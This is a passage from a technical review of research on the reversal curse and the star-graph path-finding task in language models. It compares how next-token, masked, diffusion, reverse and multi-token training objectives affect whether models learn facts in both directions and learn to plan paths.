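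Kitouni and colleagues gave each objective an architecture suited to it, so these comparisons varied the architecture as well as the objective. They report consistent results when all the objectives shared one architecture, but only in a footnote.

### Changing the loss in a pretrained model

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* makes a tighter comparison using GLM, a family of language models that can train on either next-token prediction or blank infilling, in which the model fills in a hidden stretch of text using the words on both sides. The researchers fine-tuned GLM with each loss on Berglund's invented facts, always with the name first, then gave it the description and asked for the name. The 2-billion-weight model scored 0% after next-token training and 88% after blank infilling. The 10-billion-weight model scored 0% and 74%. The starting weights, facts and training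 settings were the same, so the data cannot account for the difference. However, the attention pattern also changed, because blank infilling lets the model use text that comes after the words it is predicting.

Llama models have a causal mask, which prevents them from training this way, so a method called BICO removed the mask during fine-tuning, hid 15% of the tokens, and scored only the hidden ones. The models had not been trained to attend to later tokens, so BICO treated a token three places ahead as if it were three places behind. About half the training steps still used next-token prediction, because without them the models had trouble ending their answers. The causal mask was restored for testing. Reverse accuracy rose from 0% to 68.3% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama and to 71.7% for the 13-billion-parameter one, with no loss in the forward direction.

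BICO helped little with facts stated description first. When given the name and asked for the description, the fine-tuned models assigned the right one a higher probability, but exact-match accuracy barely changed. The researchers suspect that the models had learned in pretraining that many descriptions fit one name. The benefits were small on tasks closer to ordinary use. Accuracy on grade-school math problems posed backward rose from 5.3% to 6.5%.

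These fine-tuning results also limit the case against fixed-rate masking, since a 15% rate was enough. This may be because Llama could already write fluent text, whereas Kitouni's networks had to learn that from the masked examples too.

### Masking with the causal mask in place

Studies that compare next-token models with masked diffusion models usually use a decoder for the former and a network with bidirectional attention for the latter. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (Xue, Xie and colleagues) argues that this confounds the objective with the architecture, and evaluates masked diffusion inside a decoder instead. The most useful experiment of this kind on the reversal curse is in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025).

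Masked fine-tuning does not change a decoder's architecture or causal mask. The prompt contains an instruction to restore a document that has 5% to 95% of its tokens hidden. The model then has to produce the original document from left to right, and the loss covers only that output. If a name is hidden and its description is visible, the model has to predict the name from a context that already contains the description. Each pass through the data hides different tokens. At test time, the model receives an ordinary question with no masked text.

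Pan and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on three datasets: Berglund's invented facts, 100 biographies, and 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025, which were very unlikely to appear in the models' original training data. Each score is the percentage of words in the correct answer that also appeared in the model's answer, a more lenient measure than exact match.

| Model and training | Invented facts, name first: reverse | Biographies: reverse | Wikipedia: forward | Wikipedia: reverse |
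|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, next-token | 0.0% | 0.2% | 37.7% | 28.2% |
| Llama 8B, next-token with paraphrases | 0.4% | 0.1% | 68.5% | 39.6% |
| Llama 8B, masked fine-tuning | 94.9% | 59.8% | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| LLaDA 8B, masked diffusion | 91.3% | 69.6% | 90.8% | 77.8% |

The causal Llama model roughly matched LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with bidirectional attention, so bidirectional attention isn't necessary for learning a fact in both directions. Masked fine-tuning also worked on description-first facts, where BICO had made little difference. Llama 8B scored 92.3% in reverse on these facts, though some of that improvement may come from the more lenient scoring.

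Adding a masked copy of the document to the prompt can reasonably be called a change of objective, even though the prompt now contains extra text. To test whether the variety of prompts alone explained the improvement, Pan and colleagues replaced the masked document with random tokens, and accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. Training also failed completely when the prompt contained the document with nothing hidden, because the model could then copy its answer. The improvement depended on having to recover missing words from the rest of the document. The masked copy also adds no facts, since a program generates it from the document. Counting it as new data would mean doing the same for the masked inputs in any masked language model, and "data" would then include the choice of what to hide.

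The method takes about twice the computation per training step because the document appears twice, although Pan and colleagues found that faster learning roughly made up for this. They also found that fixed masking rates of 50% or 75% could work as well as random ones in fine-tuning.

### The name has to be a prediction target

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* identifies which part of the masked objective helps models recall facts in reverse. It compared masked language modeling with Pan's method on several datasets. Some of the facts in each dataset appeared in both orders, to show the models that the relation could be reversed, and the test used facts that had appeared in only one order. Next-token training still scored near zero. The last column of the table shows results when training never hid the source entity, the one that comes first in the training sentence, so the models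 never had to recover it.

| Dataset | Masked language modeling | Decoder with masked copies | Source entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of invented words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the lower two rows, the first two columns don't compare the methods fairly because the models also differed. The masked language model was BERT-Large, an encoder with 340 million weights, while the decoder was Gemma-3, with 4 billion weights and different pretraining. The last column is more informative, because hiding other words from the same sentences produced no reverse recall. For masked language modeling on the simple facts, even hiding the source did not reliably produce reverse recall. The only variant that consistently succeeded hid the source in some examples and the target in others.

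A further experiment tested the model without reversing the facts. The researchers trained a masked model on facts of the form "A > B", sometimes hiding A or the relation but never B. They then prompted the model for B in the original order, "A > _", and it scored 0%. B had been visible in every training example and the model had used it to predict A, but this did not teach the model to produce B.

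The researchers also looked for a single stored fact that served both directions and found little sign of one. They measured the angle between the network's activations for a fact and for its reverse, at the point where it had to answer, and found them far apart. They then used a linear probe to try to distinguish fact-and-reverse pairs from pairs of separate facts, based on the difference between the activations in each pair. For the decoder, the probe could not tell reversals from pairs of unrelated facts, and for the masked language model it mostly confused them with pairs that shared a source. Both results suggest that the network stores the two directions as separate entries, though a linear probe could miss a more complicated link between them.

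The models' completions depended on the order of the words and the relation between them, so the models had not simply learned that two words go together. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than _" with "femp".

### Why learning "_ is B" helps with "B is _"

Masked training on "A is B" includes the form "_ is B" but never "B is _", the form of the reverse question. Jeon and colleagues explain the transfer between the two forms with a one-layer masked diffusion model that separates what the network stores about two tokens from how strongly it uses that information.

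The stored part is a table like the one in the theory of next-token training. Let $Y_{B,A}$ measure how strongly a visible B favors A as the missing token (Jeon and colleagues write the subscripts the other way round). Let $\alpha_{i,j}$ be the attention weight, the share of its attention that the blank at position $i$ gives to position $j$. If B stands at position $j$, it adds

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{B,A}$$

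to the score of A at the blank. The network adds up such products over all positions and converts the scores into probabilities.

One gradient step on "_ is B", with learning rate $\eta$, raises $Y_{B,A}$ by $\eta\,\alpha_{i,j}(1 - p(A))$ and lowers the entries that link B to other tokens. This also improves the model's answer to "B is _", which depends on the same entry. Next-token training on "A is B" raises only $Y_{A,B}$. Masked training can raise both entries, because it sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B. This fits the evidence that models store the two directions of a fact separately, since each direction has its own entry. Changing the word order doesn't change which entry is used if the missing token stays the same.

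Sharing an entry helps only if the blank also attends to B in its new position. Suppose $Y_{B,A} = 10$, all other entries are zero, and the vocabulary has 800 tokens. If the blank gives B 80% of its attention in the trained order, A gets a score of 8 and a probability of about 79%. If that attention falls to 50% in the reverse order, A's score drops to 5 and its probability to about 16%, which is still far above the 1/800 that the network would assign with no stored evidence.

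How well the attention carries over depends on how the network represents position. In attention, each position produces a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another's key sets the attention weight, which controls how much of the second position's value reaches the first. That value is the evidence a token supplies. Older absolute encodings add a position signal to each token before this step, so B's value changes with its place in the sentence. Two common relative encodings, RoPE and ALiBi, alter only the match between queries and keys. RoPE rotates these vectors according to position, while ALiBi adds a bias that depends on distance. With either one, B supplies the same evidence wherever B appears, and only the attention weight changes.

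Jeon and colleagues proved that under RoPE, the raw attention scores in the two orders are positively correlated on average. The proof relies on statistical assumptions about the queries and keys, and they do not claim that real models satisfy these assumptions. Under ALiBi, the correlation is perfect because the two scores differ only by a constant.

One test of the theory used ten-token sequences containing a lowercase letter, the matching uppercase letter, and placeholders. In training, the uppercase letter always came somewhere after the lowercase one. The network then had to recover the lowercase letter whether it came before or after the uppercase one.

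| One-layer model | Trained order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Masked, absolute encoding | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Masked, RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Masked, ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The three masked models had the same data and the same loss, yet their reverse accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 99.8%. In this setting, the objective made transfer possible, and the architecture determined how much occurred. The ranking of architectures may not hold for larger networks. BERT-Large uses absolute encodings and still recovered 86.4% of the celebrity facts it had seen in only one order, although its training data also included other facts in both orders. The letter task contains no relations, so it doesn't test how a network learns which reversals are valid.

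### Large diffusion models

In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced LLaDA, a model with 8 billion weights trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens with uniform-rate masking. They tested it, without further training, on 496 pairs of adjacent lines from famous Chinese poems. LLaDA produced the next line 51.8% of the time and the preceding line 45.6% of the time. GPT-4o scored 82.7% and 34.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a next-token model from Alibaba, scored 75.9% and 38.0%.

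LLaDA's two scores are close mainly because its forward score is low. It outscored both comparison models in reverse, by 11 and 8 points, despite having less training data (Qwen2.5 trained on 18 trillion tokens). But the models were not trained on the same text. Nie and colleagues trained next-token models on LLaDA's data at smaller scales, but compared them on general benchmarks, not on reversal.

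Jeon and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison by fine-tuning five models on the same facts, always stated in one order. Two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, were diffusion models. The table gives exact-match accuracy on T-REx, a collection of facts that link an entity to a description, and on parent-and-child pairs.

| Model | T-REx, trained order | T-REx, reverse | Parent to child, reverse |
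|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 92.3% | 81.5% | 48.3% |
| Dream 7B (diffusion) | 83.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (next-token) | 87.3% | 2.8% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (next-token) | 89.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B (next-token) | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

Only the fine-tuning data were the same, so differences in pretraining could still explain part of the gap. The test also limited answers to 32 tokens, so Qwen3.5, a reasoning model, could barely reason before answering.

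Dream and Qwen2.5 make the most useful pair because Dream's developers fine-tuned it from Qwen2.5 (*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2026). The two models therefore share most of their training history, apart from Dream's later diffusion training and whatever text it used. After the same one-way fine-tuning, Dream recovered 35% of the reversed T-REx facts, while Qwen2.5 recovered 2.3%. Jeon and colleagues suggest that Dream trails LLaDA on T-REx because it retains some left-to-right bias from its original training, but they did not test this.

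## Whether the objective alone causes the reversal failure

Changing the loss can remove most of the reversal curse, but that doesn't prove that next-token prediction alone causes it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* attributed the curse only "partially" to training objectives. If the loss were sufficient, every model trained on next-token prediction would fail on reversed facts, regardless of its training text or how its input encoded names, but several teams have since found next-token models that succeed.

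### Training on reversed text

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept the next-token loss and trained the network on every string both as written and backwards. "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" becomes "space in woman first the was Valentina Tereshkova". A program detects names and keeps the words inside them in order. In the reversed version, the network has to produce Tereshkova's name after reading the description. Golovneva and colleagues compare the reversed text to a second language that the network learns alongside English.

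Another version cuts each string into random segments of up to $k$ tokens, reverses the order of the segments, and puts a marker between them, so it needs no name detector. The cuts fall in different places each time the network sees the string, so a name often stays whole if $k$ is large enough.

One test used pairs of invented entities. The training set contained every pair in one order and half of them in the reverse order too, and the networks had to produce the remaining reversed pairs.

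| Training text | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With word-by-word reversal | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| With reversal, names intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With random segments of up to 2 words | 100% | 98.4% | 22.7% |
| With random segments of up to 5 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As in Kitouni's retrieval task, word-by-word reversal also reverses the names, and this does more harm the longer they are.

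Golovneva and colleagues also used the invented biographies from *Physics of Language Models*. When the question gave all six attributes, reversal with names intact raised accuracy from zero to 99.0%, and random segments raised it to 99.8%. But when the question gave only the birth date, every version still scored about zero. In a reversed biography the name comes after all six attributes, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together. Uniform-rate masking often hides some of the attributes along with the name, which may be why it did better on such questions in Kitouni's smaller set of biographies.

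For a more realistic test, the team pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights. They trained one on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text and the reverse-trained models on half of that text in both directions, which took the same amount of computation. They trained another model on the same half in the ordinary direction only. The table gives the share of questions about celebrities and their parents that each model answered correctly at least once in ten attempts, and its average score on nine standard benchmarks.

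| Training | Celebrity to parent | Parent to celebrity | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2 trillion tokens | 3.9% | 3.9% | 49.4 |
| Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens | 2.7% | 3.2% | 47.5 |
| Both directions, names intact in 5% of reversed text | 3.8% | 10.4% | 47.6 |
| Both directions, random segments | 4.5% | 6.6% | 48.8 |

On the same text, reverse training that kept some names intact tripled the score for naming the celebrity. It also beat the model trained on twice as much text. But all the scores are low, and the ordinary models did no worse in the harder direction, so this test provides little evidence about the size of the reversal curse.

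Fine-tuning gave a clearer result. After ordinary fine-tuning on invented facts with the name first, Llama-2 with 7 billion weights scored 0% when tested in reverse. Using random segments raised the score to 99%. For facts with the description first, the score rose from 4% to 70%.

### New data or a new objective

Reverse training changes the text files and leaves the loss function in the code alone, so it looks like a change of data. The mathematics suggests otherwise. Next-token training on a string reversed token by token minimizes

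$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{t+1}, \dots, x_T)$$

where the $x_t$ are the tokens of the original string. This is the backward version of the causal loss. A programmer could get much the same training run by leaving the files alone and having the network predict each token from those after it. Keeping names intact just selects another of the $D!$ prediction orders that Kitouni and colleagues describe.

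Reverse training changes the objective if the objective includes both what the network must predict and the context it can use to predict it. The success of reverse training therefore doesn't rule out the left-to-right loss as a cause of the reversal failure. The name detector adds some information by marking where names begin and end, but random segments add none and often work as well or better.

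Lampinen and colleagues more clearly added new data. They prompted a language model to write rephrasings and reversals of each training sentence, then fine-tuned Gemini on the enlarged dataset. The additions were ordinary English sentences, and writing them required knowledge that the original sentences didn't contain, such as that "less dangerous" is the inverse of "more dangerous". Reverse accuracy on Berglund's facts rose from near zero to near perfect, but the added reversals stated those facts in the tested order, so the fine-tuned model no longer had to reverse anything.

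### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues avoided both problems. They kept left-to-right prediction and never showed the model a husband's name followed by his wife's. Instead they added statements that say nothing about who is married to whom, which they call an identity bridge. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2, with 1 billion weights, on 100 couples made by pairing real first names at random. For each couple, the training set contained these questions and answers:

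| Question | Answer | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob | 6 |
| The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice | 1 |
| The name of Bob is? | Bob | 1 |

The test question was "The wife of Bob is?" The bridge raised accuracy from zero to about 50% for both couples and parent-child pairs. Guessing among the 100 wives would give 1%.

The bridge works by making "Alice's husband" and "Bob" interchangeable. Both have the name Bob, and the model learns who the wife of "Alice's husband" is, so it can give the same answer for Bob. The bridge makes Alice a prediction target, which *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* found necessary, but the model never has to predict Alice from Bob's name.

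Ma and colleagues prove that the idea works in a one-layer transformer. Let $W$ be a table of links between entities, like the one in Zhu's proof. In Zhu's proof the network adjusts each entry separately, but here it computes $W$ as a product of two weight matrices. Gradient descent on such a product tends toward the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. This norm is small when a few patterns account for all the entries.

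A version with one couple shows the idea, leaving out the relation words and the other couples. Let the columns stand for reading Alice and reading Bob, and the rows for producing Alice and producing Bob. The forward fact requires the lower-left entry to be at least 1, and the identity statements require the same of the two diagonal entries. Nothing in the training data fixes the reverse link $g$:

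$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & g \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|W\|_* = \sqrt{3 + g^2 + 2\,|1 - g|}$$

With $g = 0$ the nuclear norm is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. With $g = 1$ it falls to 2, its minimum, because one pattern now produces all four entries. Gradient descent therefore creates the reverse link although no training example states it. Without the identity statements, the diagonal entries can be zero, and the solution with the smallest nuclear norm has only the forward link. In Zhu's table, even the identity statements would not create the reverse link, because training on "Bob is Bob" would treat Alice like every other wrong answer.

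The proof assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact negative of the vector for "husband", so the network doesn't have to learn that the relations are inverses. Ma and colleagues treat this assumption as a stand-in for what a model learns in pretraining.

The real model was sensitive to details that the theory treats as equivalent. When the bridge used the plainer statement "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse. On about 60% of test questions it copied the name in the question, giving Bob as the wife of Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% when one-token numbers replaced the names, but only 10% with three-token names. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step and favors a small nuclear norm. It was 12% with a weight decay of 0.15, 55% with 0.30 and 33% with 0.45.

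Weight decay has an even larger effect in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which trained next-token models from scratch on 1,000 invented families. The training text gave every relation for half of the families, but left out who was whose father or mother for the rest. All 27 models fit the training text perfectly. With weight decay below 1.0, they did badly on the missing facts. At higher settings, some models became almost perfect on these facts while others still failed, sometimes depending only on the random seed.

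The task is easier than it looks because all members of a family share a family name. A model can therefore copy most of the answer from the question, and guessing within the right family succeeds about a third of the time. Many missing facts also follow from others. For example, if A's husband is B and B's son is C, then C's father is B. Even so, Kim and colleagues found that some models scored above 98% and others below 40%. Because these models had the same text and the same loss, neither the dataset nor the objective can explain that difference.

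### One symbol or several tokens

Ma's results with short and long names fit a broader explanation in Wang and Sun's *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025). In their simplest experiment, each entity was a single symbol with its own learned vector, so the network never had to process or produce a name made of several tokens. They used six relations, each with an inverse. The training data gave every fact in both directions for one set of entities, but in only one randomly chosen direction for another set. They then tested the network on the missing directions.

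Ordinary decoders with 1 to 18 layers did well in Wang and Sun's tests, with mean reciprocal ranks from 0.81 to 0.975. This metric gives a question 1 point if the model ranks the right entity first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages the points. Scores were mostly higher when more entities appeared in both directions. These are each model's best scores at any point in training, so they somewhat overstate performance.

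Zhu's 24-layer model failed at reversal with one-token entities, but its training set had only 140 pairs in both orders, whereas Wang and Sun's smallest training set had 2,500 entities in both directions. The simplest version of Zhu's theory also keeps the entities' vectors fixed, so training can't adjust an entity's vector to suit several facts at once.

A result from *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* is harder to reconcile. Its next-token models were trained from scratch on all but 200 of 40,000 statements covering 1,000 entities and 20 relations, yet they still scored near zero on reversals. Random tokens surrounded each fact in that training data, while Wang and Sun used bare facts and trained for up to 3 million steps. Single symbols make reversal possible but don't guarantee it, and neither study establishes which difference in setup matters.

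Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and surname. Ten entities shared each first token, and ten shared each last token. The facts had the same structure as before and the models still trained on next-token prediction, but reverse accuracy fell to 0.0% at every depth they tried.

One of the two proposed causes is that the network represents an entity inconsistently, one way in its lower layers when reading the name and another way in its upper layers when predicting it. Without a link between these representations, what the network learns about an entity as a subject doesn't carry over to the same entity as an answer. This is close to Grosse's explanation of why depth doesn't help.

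The other proposed cause is entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs another with a similar name. Suppose a layer builds the vectors $a$ and $b$ for two entities from the same set of weights, using the activation patterns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that their names produce. If the patterns stay fixed, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ on the loss $L$ changes $a$ by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\|\alpha\|^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

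The first term is the correction that $a$ needs. The second is part of the correction meant for $b$, and it disappears only if the two patterns don't overlap. If $\|\alpha\|^2 = 1$ and $\alpha \cdot \beta = 0.5$, half of every correction to one person is also applied to the other. A shared surname can produce such an overlap even between people with nothing else in common.

### Predicting the entity instead of its name

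To test the first explanation, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts an entity's vector instead of the tokens of its name, following the predictive-embedding approach (JEPA). Its lower layers turn each name into a vector, and its upper layers take the subject and relation and predict the vector of the answer. Training pushes the prediction closer to the right entity's vector than to those of other entities in the same batch. Because the same lower layers encode an entity whether it is the subject or the answer, its representation stays consistent. The model still predicts from left to right, and the training data contain no reversed copies of the tested facts.

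Mean reciprocal rank was 0.864 in the shallowest model, which had one lower and one upper layer, and fell to 0.230 with three lower and eighteen upper layers. Wang and Sun had predicted a decline with depth because they expected entanglement to build up from layer to layer. Scores also fell as more entities shared each part of a name, and were close to zero in the deeper models when twenty entities shared each part.

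Widening the layers helped only a little. Replacing part of the lower module with a memory layer, which gives each distinct name almost its own set of weights, helped much more. Extra capacity doesn't explain the gain, since a widened module with nearly as many effective parameters did worse. But a memory layer didn't fix the failure in a model that still predicted names token by token, so separating the entities helped only once their representations were consistent.

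The design requires the researchers to specify where each entity's name ends, which determines the vectors the model predicts and compares. Ordinary text doesn't supply this information. The memory layer is also designed for a one-to-one match between names and entities, so it would hinder learning about someone with a nickname. And in the test, the model only has to rank known entities, which is easier than writing out a name.

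This experiment changes the loss as well as the architecture, though it is often described as a change of architecture. Next-token prediction failed completely with two-token names, while embedding prediction worked fairly well. When each entity was a single symbol, next-token prediction was enough, so whether the loss has to change depends on how the input represents the entities.

### Causes that act together

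Masked training does not reliably remove the reversal failure, which suggests that the objective is not the only cause. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the masked diffusion model LLaDA on 1,513 facts of the form "A's parent is B", then on questions and answers in the same direction. The model answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92% of the time but "Who is B's child?" only 47% of the time. He, Wei and colleagues traced 27% of its errors to names that the model had assembled in pieces. Their remedy, which included hiding whole names during training, raised the reverse score only to 50%.

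Direction accounts for only part of that drop. The answer to "Whose child is A?" is the parent, as in training, yet the model got it right just 24% of the time. The question stage of training also hid only the answer B, so the masked loss worked in one direction during that stage. *DiffER* is therefore better evidence that a masked loss can leave large gaps than that it fails at reversal specifically. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem in editing facts after training. A diffusion model can predict in reverse, yet an edit made for the forward question may have no effect on the reverse one.

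The failure is most complete when the text gives the fact in only one order, the name is several tokens long, and the loss scores each token only from those before it. Changing any one of these conditions can improve reverse recall. The effect of the loss depends on the other conditions, so it can't be assigned a fixed share of the failure. The loss made nearly all the difference in Pan's masked fine-tuning on one-way facts, whereas the position of the name did in the biographies, where the loss stayed the same.

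A network that sees some facts in both orders could learn from them to reverse others, but whether it does depends on the rest of the setup. Such examples did not help the biography models, while Wang and Sun's single-symbol models learned to reverse facts from as few as 2,500 entities. Jeon and colleagues found that architecture also matters under a masked loss, in their case the positional encodings.

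The stronger forms of the data-dominance claim still fail. Next-token models can learn to reverse facts, but their success often depended on weight decay, the random seed or how the input encoded a name, and a list of the facts in the training set includes none of these. The objective is one of several causes of the reversal failure. When the training text states a fact about a person with an ordinary name in only one direction, changing the objective is one of the few remedies that need no new text.

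## Predicting one token or several: the path-finding task

In the reversal experiments, next-token training never scored the reverse question, so a model could reach a perfect loss without learning to answer it. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a path-finding puzzle in which the next-token loss does score every step of the answer. Models trained with that loss still do no better than guessing, while some models trained on the same examples with a different loss solve the puzzle almost perfectly.

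### The puzzle and its shortcut

A star graph is a set of numbered nodes in which several paths leave one start node and never meet again. The model reads the graph as a shuffled list of edges (one-way links between two nodes), followed by the start node and a goal at the end of one path. It then has to write out the path to the goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three paths. Shuffled, its edges might read:

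2→7, 4→5, 1→3, 10→6, 4→9, 8→2, 5→10, 9→1, 4→8. Start: 4. Goal: 7.

The answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. Working forward from 4 means following up to three paths to see which one ends at 7. Working backward is easier because only one edge leads into each node, so 7 must come from 2, and 2 from 8. The only choice is the first step, which could be 8, 5 or 9.

Next-token training uses teacher forcing. When the model predicts a token of the answer, its input contains the correct earlier tokens and not the model's own guesses. Writing $G$ for the edge list with the start and goal, the loss on this example is

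$$-\ln p(8 \mid G, 4) - \ln p(2 \mid G, 4, 8) - \ln p(7 \mid G, 4, 8, 2)$$

To predict the 2, the model only has to find the edge that begins with 8 and copy its other end. It can predict the 7 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. A model that has learned only this trick has zero loss on the last two terms and guesses on the first, so its total loss is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

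The first term still rewards finding the right path, but it provides little gradient signal for learning how. Predicting 8 takes two correct backward lookups, and a model that has learned only one of them still does no better than chance. With $C$ candidate operations for each of $l$ steps, the model has to find one combination among $C^l$. Training on the later nodes of the answer could have taught the model the steps one at a time, but the shortcut has already reduced the loss on those nodes to zero.

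Two tests support this account. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave trained models a random first node, the models followed that path to its end at least 95.9% of the time, except on graphs with 20 paths, which the models had trouble fitting at all. And when GPT-2 Large trained only on the first node, with the rest of the path removed, it still scored 50.2% on graphs with two paths, which is about chance. So the first node is already hard to learn on its own, and the shortcut removes the help that the rest of the path could have given.

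### The same examples with a different loss

Teacherless training keeps the examples and the targets but replaces the correct earlier tokens in the input with copies of a dummy token, $\square$:

$$-\sum_{i} \ln p(r_i \mid G, \square, \dots, \square)$$

where $r_i$ is the $i$-th node of the answer. The model can no longer look up the previous node, so it has to work out the whole path from the graph. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large, already pretrained on text, got the full path right on new graphs after training on 200,000 examples of each shape. The node counts include the start.

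| Graph | Next-token | Teacherless | Next-token, path written backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With $d$ paths, next-token training succeeds about one time in $d$. The first two columns are unusually well matched, because they share the same examples, architecture, causal mask and starting weights. During teacherless training, accuracy rose first on the nodes nearest the goal, which suggests that the model learned to work backward.

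The teacherless loss removes the shortcut but is hard to minimize. On the larger graphs, models trained with it could not even fit their training data. A small GPT trained from scratch solved only the simplest graph, and Mamba, an architecture that doesn't use attention, solved none.

Kitouni and colleagues tested the objectives from their reversal experiments on the two-path version of the task. Next-token training scored 50%, the same training with reversed copies of the text added scored 49%, and uniform-rate masking, which hides a random share of the tokens, scored 100%. The 49% seems to conflict with the last column of the table, where writing the path backward solved everything. The results probably differ because Bachmann and Nagarajan's models also wrote their answers backward at test time. A model trained in both directions can learn the easy backward task and still have to guess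 when it writes forward.

Hiding the earlier answer isn't necessary, though. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, kept teacher forcing and gave the network extra output layers, or heads, so that it predicts the next $k$ tokens at once:

$$-\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p^{(j)}(x_{t+j} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Here $p^{(j)}$ is the output of the head that predicts the token $j$ positions ahead. At test time the model uses only the first head and generates one token at a time. On two paths of five nodes, predicting a single extra token ($k = 2$) was enough for 100% accuracy with 500,000 examples. Next-token models stayed at 50% however much data they had.

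Frydenlund's example graph suggests why one extra token helps so much. After "4, 8", the second head must predict 7, which the model can copy from the prompt because it is the goal. After "4", the second head must predict 2, which is one lookup back from the goal, and the first head must predict 8, which is one lookup further back. The extra targets let the model learn these lookups one at a time instead of all at once. Huang and colleagues proved a small version of this for a simplified two-layer transformer on paths of three nodes. The first layer learns to attend to the goal, and the second finds the node before it.

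The researchers also tested trees that branch at every step, where knowing the previous node is no longer enough to predict the next one. Next-token models improved with more data on these trees, but multi-token models still did better in most settings, so the benefit of multi-token prediction goes beyond blocking the shortcut. The size of the benefit varies a lot by task. On 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 28.2% with two-token prediction and 87.5% with seven-token prediction. On Countdown, an arithmetic game about reaching a target number, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

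### Next-token models that solve the puzzle

Several changes let next-token models find the path. Critics have used these results to argue that the objective does not cause the failure, but some of the changes alter the objective itself.

The easiest fix is to encode the puzzle differently. Frydenlund's 2024 paper kept each path's edges together and in order, and put the question before the graph. Small next-token decoders then solved the puzzle in every run, with two to five paths. But in this format the correct first node always sits a fixed distance before the goal in the edge list, so the model can find it by counting positions. Every run failed when the edges were shuffled. The success comes from easier data, so it is little evidence about the effect of the loss.

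More data alone did not help with shuffled edges. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) trained decoders on 100 million freshly generated graphs, and they still failed even on graphs with nine nodes. The eight edges of such a graph can appear in only 40,320 orders. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a model could in principle memorize where the answer sits in each order, but these models did not.

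This result is a problem for the convergence form of the data-dominance claim but does not refute it. Each graph has exactly one right answer, so the same behavior minimizes both the next-token and multi-token losses, and models that reached the minimum on all possible graphs would agree. The next-token models do not reach that minimum, though they might at a much larger size, which Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test.

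Frydenlund did find changes that let decoders learn the shuffled puzzle:

| Change | What it alters |
|---|---|
| Masking or replacing some earlier answer tokens in the input | Objective |
| Training the model to rank all the remaining nodes of the path | Objective |
| Naming a random node on the path in the question, not always its end | Data |
| Mixing graphs of different sizes | Data |
| Training on branching trees, then testing on star graphs | Data |

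The first two changes support the claim that the objective matters, because they alter what the model sees or has to predict without changing the graphs or questions. The other three keep the ordinary next-token loss and teacher forcing, so they refute the strong claim that next-token training cannot learn this task. Frydenlund's explanation for both groups is that each change supplies easier subproblems, much as an extra head does. For example, by learning to answer questions about a node two steps from the start, the model learns part of what it needs for a node four steps away. None of the changes worked well on larger graphs.

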